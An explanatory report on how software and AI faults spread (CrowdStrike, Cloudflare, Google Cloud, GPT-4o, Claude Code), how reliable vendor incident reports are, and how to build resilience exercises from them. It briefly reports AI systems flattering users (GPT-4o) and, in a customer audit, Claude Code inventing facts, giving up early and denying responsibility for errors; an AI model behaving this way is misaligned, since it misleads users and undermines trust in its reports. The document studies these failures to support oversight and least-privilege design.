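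## Does deeper system access make a fault do more damage?

Deeper access lets a faulty component do more harm to each computer it runs on, and usually makes repair harder. It does not determine how many computers or people the fault reaches. Google, Cloudflare and OpenAI released faulty changes that spread widely without any special access to their customers' machines.

A component's privileges are what it is allowed to read, change or stop. Privilege depth is how much of a system those privileges cover, from reading a single file to controlling the core of the operating system.

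### Kernel mode and user mode

Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes in which a processor runs Windows software. Ordinary applications, such as browsers and spreadsheets, run in user mode. Windows gives each one a private range of memory addresses, so one application can't change another's data or reach memory reserved for the operating system, and if one crashes, the others keep running.

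The core of Windows runs in kernel mode, and so do many drivers, which are programs that work closely with the operating system to control hardware or monitor activity. All kernel-mode code shares one range of memory addresses, so a driver that writes to the wrong address could damage data belonging to Windows or another driver. When a driver crashes, Windows stops the whole computer rather than continue with memory that may be corrupt.

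A user-mode program can close and restart, but Microsoft says kernel code can't do so on any operating system. Microsoft has moved some of its own complicated code into user mode, including the part that reads font files. Font files and CrowdStrike's channel files pose a similar risk because both contain outside data that a program has to interpret, and one badly formed file can expose a bug.

### Why security products run in the kernel

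Some malicious software loads before any user-mode application, so an attacker may already control the information a security product receives if the product starts later. Windows lets approved security drivers load early for this reason. It also notifies drivers when a program starts or a file changes, and a driver can block the action before it happens.

Running in the kernel also protects the security product itself. An attacker with administrator rights can often shut down an ordinary program, but a driver is harder to disable.

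The remaining reason is speed, particularly for products that inspect a lot of network traffic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* gives the more specific example of ransomware that can encrypt files in a way visible only as paging, the movement of data between memory and disk. A user-mode program can hardly inspect paging, because Windows may have moved part of the program itself to disk.

Vendors use the kernel for several jobs. Sophos, a British security company, had five Windows kernel drivers when it wrote *Endpoint security ecosystem*. One loaded early, two intercepted file and process activity, and two intercepted network activity. Sophos' *Driving lessons* acknowledges that a bad update to a driver that loads at startup may force customers to start their computers in a recovery mode.

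A security product doesn't need to do all its work in the kernel. After the July 2024 crash, Microsoft recommended putting only a small sensor there to collect data and enforce decisions, while a separate user-mode program managed and interpreted updates. With this design, CrowdStrike's missing 21st value would probably have crashed the user-mode program but left Windows running. The program might have crashed again every time it read the file, leaving the computer less protected, but the computer could still have downloaded the corrected file.

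CrowdStrike argues that user mode doesn't guarantee reliability, because some bugs in user-mode security services can also crash a computer, and an attacker who stops such a service leaves a gap in protection. Both points are fair, but kernel mode is still riskier because an unhandled error in a kernel driver stops the machine, while a user-mode bug may not.

### Testing the claim that access determines damage

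The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 seems to support the idea that a fault does more damage when the faulty component has deeper privileges. CrowdStrike's sensor had the deepest access that Windows offers, and its failure stopped millions of computers.

McAfee's faulty update of 2010 supports the rule in a different way. The scanner did not crash, but it had permission to remove files and removed one that Windows needed. If it had only been able to warn people, the same bad virus definition would have caused many false alarms, but the computers would have kept running. Privilege depth therefore includes what a component may do when it is working normally, as well as what happens when it crashes.

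Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 is an exception to the rule that deeper system access makes a fault do more damage. Service Control, the program that failed, ran on Google's servers and had no control over customers' computers. But every request to Google's cloud services had to pass through it, so when it crashed, the requests failed.

Cloudflare's bot detector was in a similar position when it failed in November 2025. It was one module in the software that carries traffic to customers' websites, and its failure stopped that traffic and then spread to other products, including the control panel's login page. Cloudflare now plans for this kind of spread between unrelated services separately from the spread of a change across its data centres.

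GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample. It had no special access to anyone's computer, so its flattery could do harm only through what users believed or decided, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A kernel driver on a few office laptops is almost the reverse case, with deep system access but few users.

A fault's total damage depends on how much damage it does in each place it reaches and how many places it reaches. A hospital with 2,000 computers might have a kernel-level security product on 100 of them and a login service that all of them use. If the security product crashes Windows, 100 people can't work. If the login service fails at the start of a shift, up to 2,000 people can't work, even though the service can't crash a computer. The 100 crashed computers may take much longer to repair, so the security product could still do more damage over a week.

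### Four factors

The cases are easier to compare on four separate factors: how much access the component has, where it sits in the path of work, how many dependents it has, and what happens to the work when it fails.

| Case | Access to customers' computers | Position in the path of work | Dependents | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows kernel | Loads when the computer starts | About 8.5 million devices hit | Stopped |
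| McAfee, 2010 | Could remove Windows files | Scans files on the computer | Under 0.5% of business customers hit | Stopped |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | None needed | Checks every request | Customers worldwide | Stopped |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | None needed | Handles visits to websites | Most core traffic | Mostly stopped; some continued with wrong bot scores |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | None needed | Wherever people relied on its answers | About 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Continued with worse answers |

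A customer can't do much about how many other organisations depend on a vendor, but it can often change the other three factors by reducing the component's permissions, providing a way around it, or deciding in advance what should happen when it breaks.

A component can be designed to fail in three basic ways. It fails open if work continues without it, fails closed if work stops, and fails stale if work continues with the last good version of its data or software.

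A hypothetical shop uses an AI model to check 10,000 card payments an hour for fraud. Normally 0.2 per cent of the payments are fraudulent, and the model stops them all. Each would otherwise cost the shop £100. The shop makes £2 on each genuine payment. If the model breaks and the system fails open, letting every payment through, the shop loses £2,000 an hour to fraud. If the system fails closed, the shop turns away 9,980 genuine payments an hour and loses almost £20,000.

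Failing open is much cheaper here, but only while fraud stays rare. If criminals discover that nobody is checking and fraud rises above about 2 per cent of payments, refusing cards becomes cheaper. The shop could also fail stale by using the previous version of the model, which would catch the familiar kinds of fraud but miss the newest.

Cloudflare concluded that its bot detector should not have stopped traffic, and identified two places where it could have contained the failure. The software that read the oversized file could have switched to a checked set of default values. If it didn't, the main traffic software could have given visitors a passing bot score and let them through when the bot module crashed. At worst, Cloudflare would have lost the latest fine-tuning of its bot detection.

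The right choice can differ within a single program, such as Google's Service Control. Letting customers exceed their quotas for an hour might be tolerable, but letting people make requests without a permission check could expose private data.

CrowdStrike had already designed its sensor to fail partly open when it finds a version of the Windows kernel that the company hasn't fully tested, turning off some of its functions to avoid a crash. This precaution did not help in July 2024 because the fault was in how the sensor read its own rules.

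Failing stale requires a good older copy, which Microsoft lacked in the Azure Front Door outage. All three choices also require a person or system to recognise the failure. McAfee's scanner and GPT-4o kept running but gave wrong results, so no fallback started.

Whether a system fails open or closed can also depend on how the next system uses its output. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older software scored every visitor zero. It failed open for websites that ignored the scores, but in effect failed closed for those that blocked low scorers.

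### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft's response to the CrowdStrike crash dealt mainly with system access. On 10 September 2024 it met with security vendors and American and European officials to discuss safer updates and ways for security products to do more outside the kernel. The participants made no decisions, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), but they identified speed and protection against tampering as problems that any replacement for kernel access would have to solve.

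In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced that selected vendors would get a private preview of its new Windows endpoint security platform in July 2025. It made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

The platform is a set of connections that let a user-mode security product monitor and block activity in Windows. The first release covers areas such as files, running processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the system's resources. Windows has mechanisms to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, according to Microsoft's *What's next*.

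Eight vendors have announced products that will use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender were due to release theirs by the end of 2026, and Bitdefender was to start with its free antivirus program. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI planned theirs for the first half of 2027. Microsoft planned only a preview of its own product, Defender, for early 2027.

These products will still use the kernel to some extent. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) described the change as a partial transition. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, called the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Microsoft's list of areas in the first release does not include network traffic, which two of Sophos's five drivers handled. Older computers are another obstacle. CrowdStrike says it ships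 one kernel-level sensor for all the versions of Windows it supports, some much older than Windows 11.

Vendors have also resisted being forced out of the kernel. At the time of the 2024 meeting, ESET, a Slovak security company, said kernel access must remain an option so that products could keep up with new threats. CRN's *Microsoft Won’t Evict Security Vendors From The Windows Kernel Anytime Soon* found no sign that Microsoft would force vendors out in the near future. In November 2026, Microsoft still described its aim as reducing reliance on kernel components.

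After the crash, Microsoft said a 2009 agreement with the European Commission had stopped it from securing Windows more tightly, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows*. Computer Weekly reported that the agreement required Microsoft to let other companies' products work with its own on an equal footing. The Commission rejected the criticism, replying that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to respond to threats, as Crofts and Hirst (2024) reported in *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*.

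According to these descriptions, the agreement required equal access rather than kernel access. Microsoft could presumably have restricted outside vendors if it had restricted Defender in the same way, although it would then have had to rebuild Defender too. Cimpanu thought Microsoft involved the vendors in designing the new platform to avoid accusations that it favoured Defender.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, hoped Microsoft would commit to restricting kernel access, according to a Wall Street Journal article listed in the Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity* (2024). A competition regulator may worry that such limits would leave customers dependent on Microsoft for security, but a security agency may worry more about another crash.

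The platform should make a repeat of the CrowdStrike crash less likely, but it does little about the other three factors. A user-mode product that can block programs could still block an essential one, as McAfee's scanner in effect did. Microsoft's recovery mechanisms cover startup problems, so they may not help if a bad rule blocks a hospital's prescription software on computers that are already running. The platform also creates a new shared dependency, because a fault in Microsoft's code could affect all eight vendors' products at once.

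### What an AI system is allowed to do

AI assistants rarely need to run in the kernel. Organisations instead give them access through logins, connections to other software, and rights to change records. Their privilege depth is what they can do without anyone else's approval.

Suppose a company uses a hosted model to check the 500 invoices it receives each day. After a faulty update, the model misreads the bank details on 2 per cent of them, or ten a day.

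| What the model may do | What happens to the ten misread invoices | Wrong payments after 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a clerk, who enters the payment | The clerk works from the invoice and notices nine | 15 |
| Prepare payments for a clerk to approve | The clerk notices seven | 45 |
| Pay invoices and update supplier records alone | Nobody checks them | 150 |

The numbers of errors that the clerk notices are invented, but the difference between the first two rows is realistic. A clerk who approves 500 payments in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. After weeks of correct payments, the clerk may well approve new ones without opening the invoices, which in practice leaves the model paying them unchecked.

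The last row is also worse than the total suggests. If the model saves the wrong bank details in a supplier's record, next month's payment will go astray too, even if the vendor has repaired the model by then.

Advice can have the same effect as action when another program follows it automatically, as with the websites that used Cloudflare's bot scores to block visitors. To learn how much access a model really has, a company should therefore trace each answer until a person reviews it or it causes a change.

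The other factors also apply to AI models. A model that fails closed can stop all payments if it checks every invoice, but only some if it checks a sample. If the purchasing, payroll and customer service departments all use the same model, one bad update can affect all three on the same day. If the model becomes unavailable, the company could pay invoices unchecked, hold them, or use an older version of the model.

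Instructions are a weaker limit than permissions. A company can tell a model in its prompt never to change a supplier's bank details, but the model may follow that instruction less reliably after an update. If the model's login lacks permission to change bank details, the payment system will reject any attempt. Windows similarly uses the processor to block applications from the kernel's memory instead of relying on them to stay out.

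In security engineering, the principle of least privilege is that each component should have only the access its job requires. CrowdStrike applied this principle to AI in 2017, when it released a machine-learning engine for detecting malicious software and ran the engine in a sandbox, a closed-off area with restricted rights.

In November 2026 the telephone company Bell Canada was investigating a breach that an AI tool appeared to have caused, Cimpanu reported. Cloudflare's accident of February 2026 is better documented, although an automated task with no AI in it caused that one. The task needed to delete only the internet address blocks that customers had marked for removal, but its permissions let it delete any customer's block, so one empty setting caused it to remove about 1,100.

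A narrower permission would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the bug. If the server had refused to delete unmarked blocks, the task would have removed only the blocks it was meant to. If the task had needed a person's approval after every 20 deletions, it would have removed 20 blocks before someone could ask why the list was so long. But a customer with 200 blocks to remove would then have to wait for ten approvals.

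Limits on access are even more useful for an AI agent, because it can choose actions its designers did not plan. Nobody can test every sequence of steps the agent might take after an update, but a company can list the records the agent can change. The company should redo the list when the vendor adds a tool or connection, since an update can widen the agent's access without changing the model.

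## How reliable are vendors' own incident reports?

Most of the detail about these cases comes from the companies whose updates failed. Their reports are usually reliable about what broke and when, but much less reliable about who was harmed and how badly. Vendors also report only the faults they found and chose to describe.

### What the reports contain

A scenario writer needs to know what triggered a fault, which checks missed it, when each thing happened, what people noticed first, what they decided, what slowed the recovery and what harm followed. The main reports cover these unevenly.

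| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Google, June 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes | Yes | Probable causes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times | Minutes, but none for detection | Minutes | Mostly days | Days | Minutes |
| First signals | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Decisions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
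| Obstacles to recovery | In separate guidance | Yes | Briefly | Partly | Yes |
| Harm | No | Services affected | No | No | Services affected |

Cloudflare's report is the most useful of the five for an exercise, because it includes the engineers' mistaken belief that they were under attack. CrowdStrike gave the times when it released and withdrew its file, but not when it learned of the crashes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 78 minutes in between the company took to notice the problem and how much it took to act.

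### First and second accounts

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update. In the first, on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and listed some planned improvements. It gave no timeline and did not explain how the update had passed testing. Willison called this account "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, gave the dates and described the training changes, the checks that failed, and the decision to launch despite some testers' unease. Willison compared it to a good report on an outage.

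OpenAI already knew most of this when it published its first account three days earlier. It had known about the testers' unease since before the launch, and it knew which evaluations it had run. Journalists were asking about the story by 30 April, so public pressure may have prompted the second account, although OpenAI did not give its reasons for publishing it.

CrowdStrike's accounts changed in a similar way. In its preliminary review of 24 July 2024, CrowdStrike attributed the release of the bad file to a bug in the Content Validator, the program that checked such files. It did not mention that the sensor supplied 20 values where the rule needed 21. It stressed, correctly, that no change to the sensor's code had triggered the crash. But on 6 August it reported that the mismatch had been in the sensor's code since February, and that the code also lacked a basic safety check.

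CrowdStrike's engineers had written a test for this kind of mismatch on 19 July, five days before the company published its preliminary review. The company may have wanted to confirm the details before publishing them, and it had already promised a fuller analysis. But a customer who read only the preliminary review would have blamed a bad file and a faulty checking tool, and would have had no reason to ask about the sensor.

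On 14 April, Fortune (2026) linked users' complaints about Claude Code to its lower default reasoning effort. Anthropic's own report, published nine days later, confirmed that cause and added two others.

Fortune wrote that Anthropic had lowered the effort in order to use fewer tokens, but Anthropic said the main reason was long delays, though it also mentioned that the change helped users stay within their usage limits. Outsiders have little way of testing claims about why a company made a change, even when they can test its effects.

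### What the reports leave out

None of the five reports includes an estimate of what the fault cost customers. The vendor may not know the total, and it has little reason to help customers calculate it. Figures for the CrowdStrike crash have come mainly from lawsuits, company filings and insurers. According to 2LT, Delta says it lost $550 million in revenue and extra expenses but saved $50 million on fuel. 2LT puts the number of affected passengers at 1.4 million.

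Figures from lawsuits need checking too, because each side has a financial interest in the amount. United's insurer told a federal court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline for its claimed losses, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

CrowdStrike's own costs are easier to find because it reports them to investors. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, records expenses related to the crash of about $60 million in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the next, after deducting expected insurance payments.

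The number of people harmed is also missing, and researchers and journalists have tried to fill this gap. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to identify the harms from sycophancy and to compare OpenAI's statements with its actions. The brief was prompted by a newspaper article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling."

Unusually, OpenAI revealed that some of its staff had doubts. CrowdStrike and Anthropic described no such disagreement in their main reports. There may have been none, or the companies may have left it out. An exercise about whether to release an update depends more on staff disagreement than on the technical cause, so the writer will often have to invent it.

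Some events never become public. For example, Chauvin and colleagues contacted AI providers about suspected changes to their models, and the providers confirmed none of them.

### How lawsuits affect what companies admit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. Its claims included gross negligence, breach of contract, computer trespass and fraud. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed some of the claims and let others, including gross negligence, continue.

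News reports of the ruling gave opposite impressions. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the airline could pursue much of its case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the claims Ellerbe had dismissed, which alleged intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expected the contract to limit any damages to less than $10 million, which would be at most 2 per cent of what Delta wants.

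Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer. CrowdStrike's published analysis helps Delta's case because it shows that the company had not run such a test. The court must decide whether that amounts to gross negligence. Stempel reported that Ellerbe's ruling also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that a judge can cite a frank statement made after a failure.

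Vendors also take a risk if they say too little or say something false. Investors sued CrowdStrike on 30 July 2024, alleging that it had made false or misleading statements. A court dismissed the case in January 2026, and the investors did not appeal. A company that fears both kinds of lawsuit has good reason to publish accurate but narrow statements.

The wording of CrowdStrike's analysis is consistent with this. Most of its six findings describe something that went wrong. The sixth states only that each new rule "should be deployed in a staged rollout" and does not mention that the July rules had gone to everyone at once. OpenAI, by contrast, said that launching the GPT-4o update was the wrong call.

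But CrowdStrike published technical detail even after it was sued. It released its long analysis a week after investors sued and a day after airline passengers did, and that analysis revealed far more than the review it had published before either lawsuit.

In March 2026, CrowdStrike reported that it could not estimate its possible losses and that Delta's case was in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The passengers had lost in the district court and were appealing. If Delta's case goes to trial, internal emails may show what CrowdStrike's staff thought about the risks before July 2024, but a settlement could keep those emails private.

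### Checking Anthropic's account against a customer's logs

The audit by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, gives an unusually detailed outside view of one vendor's fault. Laurenzo published it on GitHub before Anthropic had explained the problems with Claude Code. It covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April 2026. The logs seem to have come from one engineer, benvanik, whose post *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) contains the same analysis and describes the data as "my extensive data". Claude analysed the logs and wrote up the results.

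The audit counted Claude's tool calls, which are actions such as opening or changing a file.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model reasoned before acting. Claude Code stopped showing this reasoning in March, so the audit estimated its length from a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the reasoning were available, their lengths were closely correlated (0.97). The typical estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

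Anthropic's report confirmed that Claude Code had become worse, and the three causes it gave fit several of the symptoms in the audit. The dates match less well. The earliest cause began on 4 March. By then, according to the audit, estimated reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds, and files read per edit had dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later. Anthropic's report does not cover a decline in February.

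Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, answered the audit in an online discussion. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, which would undermine the audit's suggestion that this change was connected to the decline. But he also named another change that could have reduced reasoning. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code adopted "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason.

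Cherny later read five transcripts from a user who had complained. The user had set the effort to high, but Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to some turns and that the company was investigating. One user found that turning adaptive thinking off helped a great deal, while another still got poor results. Anthropic's report about two weeks later did not mention adaptive thinking, so readers can't tell whether the company had ruled it out as a cause.

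The audit has serious weaknesses of its own:

- Most of the January logs were lost, so the "good" period rests on about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March.
- The good period was not stable. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in its first week and 6.3 in its second.
- Much of the good period came before the date Cherny gave for the launch of Opus 4.6, so the audit may partly be comparing two models.
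- The engineer went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, on more projects. Different work could need less reading.

The engineer wrote a small program that stopped Claude from giving up early or denying responsibility for errors. It was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is one of the audit's most striking numbers but also one of its weakest, because the engineer wrote the program in response to this behaviour, and the earlier zero may only mean that the program did not exist yet.

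The audit is good evidence that Claude Code became less useful to one demanding customer, but weaker evidence about why. According to InfoQ, other users found that Claude Code was passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Anthropic's report did not address this possible explanation.

### Hindsight and missing cases

An incident report works backwards from a known failure, so the warnings stand out. Readers then tend to overestimate how easy the failure was to predict (hindsight bias). CrowdStrike's six findings look like obvious mistakes in a list, but in July 2024 its engineers had a template that had passed its tests and four rules that had worked.

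Suppose a vendor's testers feel uneasy about 20 of 100 updates. Four of the 100 turn out to be bad, including three of the 20. A reader of the reports on the four failures will find a warning in three of them and may conclude that the vendor should always listen to its testers. If it did, it would stop three bad updates and 17 good ones. That might still be worthwhile, but reports on the failures alone aren't enough to tell.

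Published cases are also a biased sample, and they underrepresent AI regressions more than crashes. Suppose vendors cause 100 large crashes and 100 serious regressions. They notice 95 of the crashes and publish reports on 60 per cent of those. They notice 40 of the regressions and publish reports on 25 per cent of those. The public record would then contain 57 crashes and 10 regressions.

Those 10 regressions would also be unusual. In each, somebody found the cause, the company agreed that it was a fault, and a fix probably existed by the time of the report. Anthropic wrote in its April report that it had resolved all three of its issues, and CrowdStrike wrote that its crash could no longer recur in the same way. A regression produces no such report if nobody finds the cause, or if the vendor accepts it for the savings it brings. A team that practised only on published cases could come to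 expect an explanation for every fault.

### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties fill some of these gaps, but mostly for regulators. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to report major technology incidents, including those caused by a supplier. Their reports must cover the cause and the financial impact, which vendors' reports leave out. The firms send these reports to their supervisors and do not have to publish them.

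AI-specific rules focus on severe harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, which mainly involve catastrophic risks. A change that made a model slightly worse at checking invoices would probably fall outside both laws, no matter how many companies it affected.

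Even a harmful regression could go unreported if providers only have to report harmful outcomes, because the provider has to learn of the harm and connect it to the model. A duty to report significant changes in the model's behaviour would apply even if the provider had not made that connection. A customer can ask for this duty in its contract, along with the right to learn the dates of changes and whether they affected its own requests.

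## How do these cases become an exercise?

A designer can turn a past failure into an exercise by keeping its mechanism, replacing the part that failed with an AI component the organisation uses, and telling participants only what people could have known at the time. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) does something similar for a whole financial system, calibrating four AI scenarios to real events, including the CrowdStrike outage and the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

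The work has six steps:

1. Choose a case that forced someone to make the decision the organisation wants to practise.
2. State the mechanism in one sentence and list the timings.
3. Replace the failed component with an AI component the organisation uses.
4. Change one severity setting at a time, and write down the reason.
5. Write injects from what participants could see, not from the cause.
6. Mark each inject as taken from a case, adapted or assumed.

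An exercise tests a plan, so the organisation needs one first. A single page is enough if it names who is allowed to turn the model off and explains how work continues without it.

### Choosing a case

The most famous failure is not always the most useful.

| What people need to practise | Suitable case |
|---|---|
| Working without a component that everything passes through | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
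| Noticing bad answers that nobody complains about | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Repairing many devices by hand | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
| Acting while the vendor's status page is down | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
| Telling overlapping faults apart | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |

Grance and colleagues advise keeping scenarios short, which is a reason to build each exercise around one case, though the designer may still need to borrow details from another. Incident reports mostly describe the vendor's side, so ECU Health's timeline or Ventrata's messages to its customers can be better guides to what a customer would see.

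### Keeping the mechanism and changing the component

The mechanism should fit in a sentence that names no products. For Cloudflare's November outage, that sentence could be "A routine data file exceeds a limit in the software that reads it, and the software stops all the work that passes through it." The main timings, counted from the first errors, are 3 minutes to the alarm, 1 hour 37 minutes to the first reduction in impact, 2 hours 9 minutes to a confident diagnosis and 3 hours 2 minutes to a correct file.

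Suppose a bank uses an AI classifier to estimate the fraud risk of every card payment, and a supplier sends the classifier a new data file every five minutes. The classifier is a close substitute for Cloudflare's bot detector because both score every request, rely on a file that changes constantly, and can stop everything that depends on them.

The designer should check the details with the engineer who runs the system. If the bank's software lets a payment through whenever the classifier takes more than half a second to respond, a classifier crash would not stop any payments. Participants would point this out within minutes, and the session would turn into an argument about the scenario.

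### Making the fault worse

The designer can adjust when the fault starts, how long it lasts, how much of the work it affects, whether the fallback works, and what the component may do without approval. The designer may be tempted to make all of these worse at once.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) advises financial firms to base their cyber recovery work on "severe but plausible" scenarios. A scenario soon becomes implausible if it combines several unlucky events. Suppose one fault in ten starts at the busiest time, one in ten lasts unusually long, and one in ten coincides with a broken fallback. If these were independent, only one fault in 1,000 would have all three.

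Two problems in a scenario sometimes share a cause. Cloudflare's outage, for example, also took down the login page that customers needed for their own workarounds. A designer who can point to a shared cause like this has good reason to include both problems.

Changing one setting at a time also makes sessions comparable. If a team copes well with a fault on a quiet Tuesday and badly with the same fault on a busy Friday, the designer has some evidence that the workload caused the difference.

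### Writing the injects

For each inject, the designer should ask who could have this information at that moment and how it would reach them. "At 10 a.m. a malformed file crashes the classifier" is a bad inject because a duty engineer would know only that the classifier was suddenly passing almost no payments, and nobody at the bank would know why. The facilitator keeps the cause on a separate sheet.

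Real incidents also produced misleading clues. For example, Cloudflare's status page failed at the same time as its network. An exercise without such clues would be too easy. The facilitator should also hold back some facts until a participant asks for them, since knowing what to ask is part of the skill.

The labels in the last step record how closely each inject follows a real event. "Taken" means the event happened in a named case at about the same point. "Adapted" means it happened, but the designer changed the setting, timing or people. "Assumed" means the designer made it up. If a manager objects that something would never happen, the facilitator can check the label to see whether it has. After the exercise, an organisation should hesitate to spend much money on a weakness that appeared only in response to an assumed inject.

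### A payments classifier that crashes

The participants work for the bank, and the session lasts about two and a half hours. The designer has made the outage more severe in one way, by moving it from a Tuesday, when Cloudflare's occurred, to the last Friday of the month, when many employers pay wages and people spend more. In the scenario, the first payments fail at 10:00.

| Time | Who receives it | Inject | Origin |
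|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | Duty engineer | The share of payments that the classifier passes has fallen from 97 per cent to 4 | Adapted: Cloudflare's alarm came after 3 minutes |
| 10:08 | Duty engineer | The figure returns to normal, then drops again five minutes later | Adapted: Cloudflare's network kept failing and recovering |
| 10:15 | Head of customer service | 900 callers are waiting, and a post online says that hackers have hit the bank | Assumed |
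| 10:20 | Security team | The supplier's status page does not load | Adapted: Cloudflare's page also failed |
| 10:35 | Payments manager | Nobody can log in to the supplier's control panel to bypass the classifier, but one engineer has an access token from another project | Adapted: Cloudflare's login failed, but tokens worked |
| 11:00 | Supplier manager | The supplier's first notice says it is investigating errors | Taken: Google Cloud, June 2025 |
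| 11:37 | Duty engineer | The supplier moves the bank to an older version of the classifier, which passes 100 per cent of payments | Adapted: Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor the same score |
| 12:09 | Supplier manager | The supplier blames a data file and rules out an attack | Taken: Cloudflare |
| 13:02 | Duty engineer | The current classifier is working again with a correct file | Taken: Cloudflare |
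| 14:00 | Fraud team | About 85,000 payments went through after 11:37 without a working fraud check | Assumed |

The facilitator should play the first 40 minutes in real time, because the pressure is greatest then, and jump between the later injects.

The main decision is whether to let payments through unchecked. If participants ask, the facilitator can give them these invented figures. The bank handles 60,000 card payments an hour, of which 42,000 are for less than £50. Fraudsters make 0.1 per cent of the small payments, worth £30 each on average, and 0.3 per cent of the larger ones, worth £400 each.

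| Choice | Payments refused per hour while the classifier is down | Fraud losses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the supplier | Nearly 60,000 | Almost none |
| Let payments under £50 through | Nearly 18,000 | About £1,300 |
| Let everything through | None | About £22,900 |

Letting the small payments through looks like the best choice, but somebody must have the authority to order it and the software must be able to do it. Participants also have to decide whether to treat the event as an attack, whether to use the engineer's token, and what to tell customers before the supplier has told the bank anything.

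The inject at 11:37 tests whether participants notice that the classifier has stopped blocking payments. It normally stops 3 per cent of them, so if 100 per cent are going through, it is no longer stopping any. A team relieved to see payments moving may miss this. If participants have already bypassed the classifier, the facilitator should drop the inject and give them a rising count of suspected fraud instead.

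An observer should record when the group decides what to do about unchecked payments, and whether it waits for the diagnosis at 12:09 first. It shouldn't need to wait, since the choice is much the same whatever broke the classifier. The observer should also note when someone questions the 100 per cent figure, and how often the bank updates its customers. Cloudflare (2026) now promises updates at regular intervals during an incident, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when there is no news. A bank that sent an update every half-hour from 10:30 would have sent six by 13:02.

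Questions for the debrief:

- Who could have approved the bypass if this had happened at 3 a.m.?
- What did people do differently because they suspected an attack?
- Should the bank check the 85,000 payments, and what would it do about the bad ones?
- Which of the group's decisions depended on information that only the supplier had?

### The same fault on tills that need repair by hand

In this variant, the classifier runs on a retailer's tills, and the bad file stops them from starting. The retailer has 400 shops with five tills each. About 60 per cent of the tills crash, the same share as at ECU Health, so 1,200 need repair. The file goes out at 10:00.

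| Time | Who receives it | Inject | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Shop managers | Most tills are frozen and show the same error after a restart | Adapted: CrowdStrike |
| 11:18 | IT director | The supplier has withdrawn the file, and the chief executive asks why the tills are still down | Timing taken from CrowdStrike; question assumed |
| 11:40 | IT director | The recovery keys are on a server that has also crashed | Adapted: some CrowdStrike customers could not reach their keys |
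| 13:30 | Help desk | One till has recovered after its fourth restart | Adapted: some computers downloaded the corrected file in time |
| 15:00 | Shop managers | A caller who claims to be from IT asks for a till's recovery key | Adapted: ECU Health warned staff about such scams |

The hard decision is how to divide the repairs between technicians and the help desk. If 20 technicians can each visit five shops a day, they need four days to reach every shop. The help desk could instead talk shop staff through the repair. At 25 minutes per till, 1,200 tills would take 500 hours, or about two working days for 30 people. But staff would then be reading recovery keys over the phone all day, so the scam call comes during this stage of the exercise.

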